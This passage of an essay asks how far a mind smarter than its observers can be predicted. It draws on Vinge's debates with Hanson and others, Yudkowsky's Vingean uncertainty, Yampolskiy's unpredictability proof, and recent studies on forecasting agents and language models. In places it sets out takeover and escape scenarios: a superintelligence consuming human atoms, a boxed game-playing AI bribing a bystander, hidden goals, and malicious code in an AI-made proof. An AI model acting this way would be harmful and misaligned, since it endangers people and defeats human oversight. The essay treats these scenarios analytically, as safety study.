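Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and objected that a prediction does not have to be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who followed the news knew that he probably would. If nothing about superintelligence were predictable, no future would be more likely than any other, which Nielsen thought ridiculous.

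Nielsen suggested starting with what physics rules out. In 1982 two groups of researchers worked out, using only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, that quantum mechanics forbids any device that can copy an unknown quantum state. A superintelligence could not build such a device either, and we can know this without understanding its thoughts. Nielsen conceded that these limits were arguably not the interesting part, and he was not sure how much anyone could say about the politics or economics of a superhuman world.

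Vinge accepted the examples. He recalled having once claimed, or had a character claim, that after the singularity people might attain any goal they could state, provided someone could objectively measure success. Nielsen had shown that some clear goals would remain out of reach. But Vinge's original claim had led up to a question: "So, what do you do after that, Human?" This moves the mystery from what superhumans could do to what they would want after they had done everything humans know how to ask for. Bostrom would answer that they would want whatever their makers wanted. Nielsen's method can't be used to answer the question, because we can't infer from the laws of physics what anyone will find worth doing.

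### Why a goldfish fails

Hanson's own comment attacked the comparison with goldfish for assuming that creatures stand in a single line from stupid to clever and that none can understand another much further along. The sciences of mind describe intelligence as having many dimensions. They distinguish especially sharply between restricted systems, which can do a few things well, and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Human language is general in this sense, and a goldfish has nothing like it.

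On this account, a goldfish fails to understand people because it seems unable to understand anything abstractly, not because people are too far above it. Hanson pointed out that some very stupid computer programs can take in most of what people care to explain to them, if the explanation is detailed enough. Humans can already understand things abstractly, and they have a developing science of minds to work with. The best account of the most competitive new minds may require concepts nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop those concepts or learn them from someone else. People had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. A group can also understand a subject that is too complex for one person.

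Vinge summarised this fairly, as the view that any creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels in some general way, "though perhaps slowly". He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against it and offered intuitions instead. He acknowledged that several of these depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, especially on analogies with distributed computer systems. One intuition was that higher technologies might allow styles of cognition radically different from ours. Hanson granted that they might, but people may still be able to study a different style of thinking. Biologists, for example, know a fair amount about how bats navigate by echo.

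On 19 September, near the end of the open discussion, Vinge told the list that the coming change would very likely be on the order of the difference between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)". Chimpanzees recognise individuals, form alliances and learn from one another, and a chimpanzee that lives with people can predict quite a lot of what they will do. The chimpanzee comparison therefore supports only the mild form of the unknowability claim. Vinge needed the goldfish comparison for the strong form, and Hanson had given a good reason to think that comparison was wrong.

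The weak point in Hanson's case is the word "slowly". A person with a pencil and unlimited time could follow every step of a large computer program and still not know what it was for. Suppose that explaining one superhuman idea took a team of experts ten years. The idea would be understandable in Hanson's sense, but the explanation would be of little use to people who had to respond to the idea within days.

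Later writers faced the same difficulty. On the forum LessWrong, DragonGod asked whether an artificial mind could think something that no human could understand in a billion years. One commenter replied that the question is legitimate but makes no practical difference, because a machine powerful enough to destroy humanity would be just as dangerous if it were only quantitatively better. Another example in the discussion was a medieval lord facing someone who is making gunpowder. The lord could presumably learn the chemistry in a few years with a patient teacher, but he could not learn it during the siege.

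### Ants, syrup and bait

Finney made a different argument in a message he first posted in July 1998. Some people compared humans with insects instead of goldfish, and he thought even this comparison proved less than they supposed. Insects may not understand anything, but their instincts act as a working model of the world, including people. A butterfly flies away from large animals, including humans, some of whom try to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long thrived around humans. They can't predict most of what people do, but they predict what affects them well enough to survive. Humans might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about posthumans without coming close to the full power of their thoughts.

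Hanson liked the analysis but thought it missed what was disturbing about ants. People usually kill ants when they can, because nobody can strike a bargain with one. If people could offer ants a cup of syrup to pick up the dust inside a chalk line, they would love ants, and the ants' future would be secure. Software is usually much stupider than ants but has better prospects, because anyone can tell it what to do. Humans can likewise be told to do a very wide range of things. Hanson thought that if posthumans found people useless, it would be because people could not do the work, or could not do it as cheaply as some competitor.

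One problem with Finney's argument is that insects have had a very long time to adapt to large animals, and the lineages that adapted badly are gone. Humans would meet their first superintelligence with no such history. Another problem is that somebody cleverer can exploit a simple model if they know about it. Ant bait kills colonies by exploiting the ants' expectation that sweet things are food, which is usually correct.

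Yudkowsky, then an unknown enthusiast, answered Finney by reducing the matter to three questions. Would superintelligences still need atoms and care about efficiency? Would they consider humans valuable? If so, would they force people to upgrade? He worked out the consequences of various combinations of answers, which ranged from extinction to something like godhood. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, for example, "we're dead". He said he knew excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and that they changed every month. His ignorance was nearly total but ordinary, in that he could say exactly what he did not know and what difference the answers would make. The strong form of Vinge's claim should not allow him to know even that much.

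### The will of God

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who wrote about future technology, was more worried about how the word "unknowable" affected conversations. He distinguished several meanings of "singularity". One was a prediction horizon, the date after which things become too weird to foresee. Another was what he called the Transcension, in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable. Damien Broderick reported, in a comment that More and Vita-More reprint, that Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous idea. Many discussions of it stopped when somebody said that nobody could predict anything about the world afterwards, much as a believer may end an argument with "It is the Will of God". The idea also left people feeling helpless.

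Hanson and Bostrom both called the idea a mental block. Hanson added that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the later world. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans and to disown the "opaque wall", since Vinge plainly liked to think about what was behind it.

Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans despite his intuition that they were unknowable, and that if the transition was slow, such speculation was "a matter of life and death". He added that he had used the zones to try to give himself "a playing field where I can actually play with the different possibilities". He meant this fairly literally. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, had proposed listing every assumption on which accounts of the singularity differ and tabulating all the combinations. Vinge liked the plan and remarked that, for a science fiction writer, almost every cell would have stories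 in it. A galaxy with many Powers in its outer region can include many of these combinations at once.

Vinge also acknowledged the religious overtones, and suspected he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need. When Yudkowsky argued in his comment that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, Vinge wrote that he wanted to say "Yes, yes!" but noticed that the same two claims had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not they were true. He did not apply the same suspicion to the claim that superhuman minds are "unknowable", an idea with at least as long a history in religion.

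Vinge used the word loosely, as his 1996 essay shows. He asks what the world will be like when machines move beyond human grasp, and answers that this is beyond human knowing because the major players will be like gods. A few sentences later he describes how they will compete, share what they know and divide themselves up for different jobs.

### What Vinge gave up

In his reply to Hanson, Vinge distinguished a "mild form" of his claim from a strong one. The mild form was that technology in a superhuman world would, at the very least, be qualitatively different from past technology and less knowable, and he still considered this very credible. His intuition still supported the strong form, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible.

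He then conjectured that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no cleverer than a person, which would have surprised readers of his interviews. In humans, he pointed out, the self-aware part is probably a very small part of the mind's activity, and it relies on the rest for many things, including creativity. He drew on Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which describes a mind as a crowd of simple agents. A superhuman might have a far more complicated crowd, with something at the top that makes decisions from what the lower agents send up. That part might not seem much deeper than a human being, and from outside the creature would be a lot like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

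If this is right, people could talk to a superhuman and follow much of what it said about itself, but neither they nor the superhuman could follow how it reached its conclusions. Vinge had already written a character rather like this in Pham, an ordinary man who gives shrewd advice about guns and radios and can't inspect the part of his mind it comes from. Pham may be a better portrait of this kind of superhuman than any of the Powers, though Vinge did not make the connection in his replies.

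Sullivan, who had argued with Crosby about the novel two years earlier, took the idea further on the mailing list. He wrote that large companies already work this way. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and a chief executive with an ordinary mind makes decisions based on more processing than any mind could do. He also compared the Beyond with the modern world. The High Beyond sells things that poorer regions cannot make even when they understand them, and rich countries do the same because their laws and habits of trust let them organise more people. Sullivan thought the singularity had in some respects already happened, and that people had found they could live with it.

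Hanson was "mostly satisfied" by Vinge's replies. He wrote on 7 September that Vinge evidently did not mean "unknowable" literally, though for some reason he still liked the word, and that it was hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson wanted to move on to the question of speed. Nine days later Vinge repeated his two points to the list and added that they left the form of the posthuman world "not at all specified or restricted". Vinge ranked the possibilities as he might bet on them, putting a very sudden takeoff from finely distributed computing first and no singularity at all, because people never learned to manage complex software, second. Hanson gave up, writing that he had tried to focus the discussion on a definite theory and that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did.

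That was a little unkind, but Vinge had made his position safe by making it vague, and he did not keep to it. In 2003 he told Blaschke, in Strange Horizons, that the world after the change was "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it, and he did not mention the mild form. In a passage that More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he used both forms close together, calling the change "essentially unknowable" and then unknowable in a different way from earlier technological change. Perhaps the strong form was easier to say to an interviewer. But he had told Hanson that he was still drawn to it, so he may well have meant it.

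### Less knowable than what?

The strong form should have been abandoned after the 1998 exchange. Vinge defended it only with intuitions, and it is inconsistent with his own guesses about superhumans and even with his preference for a slow transition. Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would spread through space and rearrange the matter it reached also counts against a weaker claim that a defender could make, that people can know nothing important about the later world. Whether or not it is correct, the prediction bears directly on whether a superintelligence would use the atoms in human bodies, which is important.

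The mild form of the claim survives, but it needs a standard of comparison. Vinge said that the later world would be less knowable than past advances, and people were never good at predicting those. Sandberg remarks in another chapter of More and Vita-More's collection that experts are usually poor at long-term forecasting even without singularities. Alexander Chislenko, who wrote on artificial intelligence, went further in his comment. He thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, because the future mix of people and machines would confuse them about equally whatever happened. If the claim is only that forecasts will get worse, the decline may be small because they are already poor.

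The mild form is more informative as a claim about understanding. Vinge thought Mark Twain could catch up with the twenty-first century in a day or two. The mild form then means that a person of today, shown round a superhuman world by a willing guide, would need far longer and would miss far more. Nothing in the 1998 exchange refutes that. The difficulty also depends on who the visitor is. Vinge told Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, that his friend Moravec planned to ride the curve of rising intelligence and so expected no such trouble.

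The novels need less than the mild form. They need Powers whose thoughts Vinge could not write, and his own limits as an author guarantee that. They also need Powers that would take over any region they could live in, since otherwise he could have left them in the background and kept his human empires. Nielsen questioned this second requirement. He pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and said superhuman machines might have no interest in ruling people. Vinge agreed that humans and superhumans might coexist, but feared that "second and third rate superhumans" would still be stuck in human territory. The Blight, which he later called a bottom feeder, is a superhuman of that sort.

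The zones would also be necessary if Bostrom were right and superintelligences were largely predictable. An author can easily describe a galaxy of park benches, but it has no characters to write about. If the first superintelligence spreads in every direction at nearly the speed of light and rearranges whatever it reaches, human characters need a border it can't cross even more than they would if its plans were unknowable.

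## What can be predicted about a mind smarter than the predictor

By 1998, Vinge's critics had weakened the claim that superintelligence is unknowable, but nobody had worked out in general which facts about a smarter mind are hard to predict. Yudkowsky later tried to do so, starting from Vinge's rule that an author who could always write what a fictional genius would say next would have to be a genius too. The same reasoning applies to predicting a real genius.

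His usual example is Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer. It beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, by 3.5 points to 2.5 according to *Chess and Informatics*. The general claim, in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, is that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones wherever perfect play is out of reach. (Arbital was an online encyclopedia, and Yudkowsky wrote many of its entries on artificial intelligence.) For Deep Blue, the argument runs as follows:

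1. Deep Blue plays chess better than a certain person.
2. If this person could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, without a machine's help and in the time a game allows, the person could always make that move.
3. Anyone who always makes Deep Blue's moves plays as well as Deep Blue.

The person therefore cannot predict every move, and even the people who wrote the program cannot. If they had been able to foresee all its moves, it would have played no better than they did.

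This is a much weaker claim than unknowability, because it covers only the exact moves and leaves open whether people can foresee where the moves will lead.

### The next move and the end of the game

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines visiting an unfamiliar city where a friend offers to drive him to the airport. He cannot predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and made different turns. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough and knows the roads.

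Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defines its title term as being less sure of a smarter agent's actions than of their result. As a chess program improves, a weak opponent gets worse at guessing its next move but more certain of losing.

Someone who can't predict a smarter mind's choices can still test the belief that it is smarter by looking at outcomes. Yudkowsky raised the worry that his own belief that Kasparov was better than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", might only express ignorance. He was too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and in any position he would have guessed the same move for both, the best one he could see. But he expected Kasparov to beat Mr. G, and a win by Mr. G would count against his belief.

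Arbital's example of RandomBlue makes the difference precise. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, as White does at the start of every game, and a forecaster who knows only the rules gives each a 5 per cent chance. This forecast is uncertain but well calibrated, since one in twenty of the moves given a 5 per cent chance will occur. RandomBlue is an imaginary player that picks its moves at random using the forecaster's probabilities, so the forecast of the next move is the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue.

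The forecast of the game is very different. Suppose, for simplicity, that half the moves in every position are sound and half lose. RandomBlue's chance of making 40 sound moves in a row is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, while Deep Blue will probably make all 40.

A forecaster with unlimited computing power could not give two players the same probabilities at every turn but different chances of winning against the same opponent. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it, so the move probabilities determine the chance of winning. People can expect different results only because they cannot do this multiplication for every possible game. They rely instead on knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it. With enough computing power, they could use that knowledge to improve the forecast of each move, and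 the 5 per cent estimates would disappear.

A surprising move should also change the forecaster's expectations in opposite directions for the two players. No move is more surprising than another when all have 5 per cent, so suppose the forecaster gives an obvious capture 40 per cent and a quiet retreat 1 per cent, and the player retreats. The forecaster should expect to do worse than before if the player is Deep Blue, because the machine presumably compared the retreat with the capture and found something good. Against RandomBlue, the forecaster should expect to do better, because an unlikely draw has probably produced a bad move.

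How well RandomBlue plays depends on who supplies the probabilities. A strong grandmaster's forecasts would make it a respectable player. If someone always gave 100 per cent to the move Deep Blue would make, RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue. Vinge's Principle rules out only a weaker player making such perfect forecasts.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay found none of this remarkable. One pointed out that a thermostat set to 20 degrees lets you predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. That is true, and it shows that the pattern does not require a superior mind. Another suggested a pinball, which always ends up in the hole even though nobody can follow its bounces. A third replied that the pinball is different because the probabilities of its individual bounces are enough to work out where it will finish. Doing the same with a forecaster's probabilities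 for Kasparov's moves would give the result for a random player, so to predict that Kasparov will win, you also have to know that he wants to.

The main weakness of Vingean uncertainty as a guide to superintelligence is that it depends on knowing the goal. The rules of chess specify the player's goal, and the friend has agreed to drive to the airport. A superintelligence's goal might be the hardest thing to find out about it, and without knowing the goal, we learn almost nothing from predicting that it will succeed. Bostrom's attempt to list the possible futures had the same difficulty.

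Arbital offers a partial way around this. Suppose explorers found a giant alien machine with rigid metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could infer that its builders were clever and that it distributed energy efficiently, even if they had no idea what the energy was for. They could infer this because some means, such as energy, are useful for many different goals. This idea is called instrumental convergence. It supports Bostrom's prediction that superintelligences would spread through space, but it isn't enough to predict what they would do there.

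### Where the principle runs out

Vinge's Principle does not apply to very simple games. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of tic-tac-toe. People who know the basic strategy already play it perfectly, so a superintelligence could only draw with them, and they could foresee its moves except where several are equally good. But Yudkowsky adds that this holds only while the machine is confined to the game. If it could turn its circuits into a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent, it would be playing in the real world, which is much more complicated than tic-tac-toe.

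Another objection, from a reader of Arbital's entry, is that anyone could in principle find Deep Blue's exact move by carrying out its program with pencil and paper. The argument therefore has to exclude machines and limit the predictor's time. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, that Deep Blue evaluated 200 million moves a second. A person who spent one minute on each move, without sleeping, would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of Deep Blue's search and about 68,000 years to reproduce three minutes.

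The reader suspected that Deep Blue was therefore only faster than people, not more intelligent, which in Vinge's terms would make it only weakly superhuman. But the same argument would rule out any strongly superhuman program, since a patient enough clerk could carry one out by hand. The clerk would learn what the program did without understanding why. Someone with a second copy of the machine could use it to predict the first very quickly, but the copy would be doing the predicting.

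The argument also requires the forecaster to be right every time. Even a club player can often guess a champion's next move, for example when there is only one sensible way to recapture a piece. Someone who could predict 19 of every 20 moves would miss about two in a 40-move game, and could still be a much weaker player than the champion, because a single blunder can lose a game. But for people trying to protect themselves from a superintelligence, the moves they failed to predict might be the ones that mattered.

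Unpredictability isn't a sign of superior intelligence either. RandomBlue is unpredictable and plays terribly. Yudkowsky notes that a program can also surprise people because it searches among options they rarely consider, even if it is less competent overall. He thinks this could explain most anecdotes about programs doing surprising things.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, extended the argument from chess to all decisions, using a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

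Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a system will take, even if we know its final goals. Under that definition, the proof excludes predicting every decision correctly, but leaves open whether someone could predict most of them, put good odds on them, rule some out or foresee the result. He says himself that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. Much of his paper surveys what people may be able to predict, and the survey includes comments that Bostrom and Nielsen made to Vinge.

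Cellular automata are grids of cells that change by simple rules. For some of them, the only way to find the exact pattern at a later time is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that a coarser automaton could still reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some of these, without the details.

The weak step in the proof is the inference that anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence must be as smart as it is. A person could predict what a superintelligence will do by asking it, if it answers truthfully, without becoming any smarter. The proof therefore has to be limited to people who rely on their own reasoning. With that condition and the earlier ones about time and machines, it is sound, but it shows little more than that nobody can do all the thinking a superintelligence does.

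Yampolskiy's proof does not establish his conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", though the conclusion may be true. Making a system safe requires ruling out harmful actions, and people can sometimes do that without knowing which harmless action the system will choose. For example, a chess novice can't predict Deep Blue's next move but knows it won't be an illegal one.

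### What a record of behaviour reveals

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out when an observer who has watched an agent in one environment can rule out actions the agent might take in another. The paper assumes that the agent acts as if it had a model of cause and effect, and that it chooses the action with the best expected result according to that model. It also assumes that the model is right about the effects of the agent's actions in the familiar environment. An agent is "weakly predictable" if the observer can rule out at least one action in the new environment, and "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all but one.

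Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the familiar environment, 40 per cent of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. A works for half of these patients and B works for all of them. Each treatment works for a third of the other patients. Overall, A succeeds 40 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent, so the AI prescribes B. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which brings them all to that same level of blood pressure.

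B may not be the better treatment for these patients, though it looks like the obvious choice. The observer has seen the treatments used at that blood pressure only in people who had it naturally, and those people may differ from the others in fitness or some other unrecorded trait. Under one model that fits all the data, A would succeed in 20 per cent of the new patients and B in 80 per cent. Under another that fits equally well, A would succeed in 80 per cent and B in 40. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has learned, so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

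In general, the observer can test whether to rule out an action by assuming the best about it, and the worst about the alternative, wherever evidence is missing. Here the observer has no evidence about 60 per cent of patients. If B fails for all of them, it succeeds for only 40 per cent of patients overall. If A works for all of them, it succeeds for 80 per cent overall, so the observer cannot rule A out. If 90 per cent of patients had naturally had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, B would succeed at least 90 per cent of the time and A at most 55 per cent. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose A.

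Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the observer and the agent know that something has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any action, however long the record. Hidden goals also make prediction harder. In the original example, the AI's own estimate might put B as much as 40 percentage points below A. If the AI has instead formed its own idea of health, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90 per cent of the cases where that measure counts a patient as well, the guaranteed limit loosens to 64 points. If the two ideas of health have no known connection, the limit loosens to 100 points, which makes the record useless.

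A brilliant observer with unlimited computing power would face these limits even when watching a rather dull agent, so they are a separate source of uncertainty from Vinge's Principle. The agent's competence actually helps the observer, who can rule out an action only by assuming that the agent will not choose something it considers worse. But the observer in these theorems has a complete list of the agent's options, and a strongly superhuman mind would probably have options that nobody had thought to list.

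### Good moves in hindsight

People can sometimes recognise a good idea that they would never have predicted. Yudkowsky imagines showing ways to cool a house to someone from the eleventh century. Running cold river water over the walls would make sense to them, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not unless somebody explained it or switched one on. They would lack the facts needed to see why it works. He calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can win with options that people would not recognise as good even after seeing them.

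Chess can test how far human recognition goes, because the best programs are clearly superhuman. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for "concepts", patterns that distinguish the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept those that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

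They then tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the experiment also measured how well the best human players could predict a stronger one. The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) afterwards. One improved from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

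In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on the same square one move later, after using it to provoke Black into advancing a pawn near the king. In the line AlphaZero had calculated, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which normally loses. Here it leaves White with the better position, but White would be lost if the pawn had not advanced. A good player can see why the detour was worth making once someone has pointed this out.

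The improvement may have other causes. There was no comparison group, the later puzzles may have been easier, and the lesson may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They had also discarded 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts when they selected for teachability. Some of those were probably familiar or useful in only one position, but the grandmasters still saw only concepts that the researchers had picked because a weaker player could learn them. The study supports Hanson's view that people can learn some of what a better mind knows, but it does not show how much. Even after the lesson, four of the best players in the world missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves.

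### Forecasting language models

Researchers have also tested how well people and programs can predict language models' answers. These experiments bear less directly on Vinge's Principle, because the models were not smarter than everyone trying to predict them. But they help show what besides superior intelligence makes a mind hard to predict.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that people predicted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4 more accurately when they could read its explanation of a related answer. The participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer, and a slightly different question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car and then whether it could outrun a sports car. They guessed how GPT-4 would answer the second question, first without its explanation of the first answer and then with it. Two language models that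 took a similar test on explanations from GPT-4 and two other models also guessed more accurately with the explanations. The weaker one improved by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger one by about 15, because the stronger one already predicted the answers fairly well without the explanations.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one language model predicted how another would answer related questions, and the second model's explanations again contained useful information for every model tested.

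In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) studied the reverse case, in which the predictors were much more capable than the model they predicted. They gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 the reasoning that a small model wrote before answering, and asked them to forecast how often it would repeat its answer if asked again and which parts of the question had affected the answer. They also trained a copy of the small model on records of the original's behavior to make the same forecasts. The copy did better than either large model with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing, and the result was the same for a second, even smaller model.

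The large models read the reasoning as ordinary English, but a model's written reasoning is often an unreliable account of how it got its answer. The trained copy had learned what the words tended to mean for that particular model. Superior intelligence was evidently not enough to predict a simpler mind, and long familiarity with that mind made up for much of a forecaster's lack of intelligence. The study did not test whether a weaker forecaster could do the same with a much stronger mind.

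How predictable a model is also depends on how its makers train it. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), an outside program predicted a model's behaviour correctly 73.0 per cent of the time. Two ways of training the behaviour raised this to 78.5 and 81.5 per cent, even though the program could not see the rules the model was supposed to follow. The builders of a superintelligence might also be able to make it more predictable. Vinge would have doubted that they would try, since he expected competition to favour the most capable machines.

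### Seventeen million lines

A recent proof illustrates the difference between predicting a result, checking it and following it. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He released it as a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, with no accompanying paper. This is not evidence about superintelligence, since a mathematician and an AI worked together on a problem that people had set.

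Mathematicians knew exactly what a proof of the hypothesis would establish long before one existed. But nobody could have predicted the lines of the proof, because anyone who wrote them out in advance would already have proved the hypothesis.

Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the process. Experts had already vetted a short formal statement of the hypothesis, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. Several other programs then checked the steps, including two that have been proven unable to accept a false proof. Nobody had to understand more than the statement itself.

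The proof was harder to follow than to check. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files of the proof passed his checks on 21 November. He also began a guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems. By the next day it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, which also passed. Mathematicians may well come to understand the proof completely, but they knew it was correct before they understood it.

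The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere with them. Drexler had wanted people to treat the results of confined superhuman machines in much the same way, and Vinge had worried about the "helpful advice" such machines might give. A proof is unusually safe advice, because people can agree beforehand on what counts as success and then check every step without trusting the author. When Pham recommends guns and radios, his friends have no such test and can find out whether he is right only by arming the Tines.
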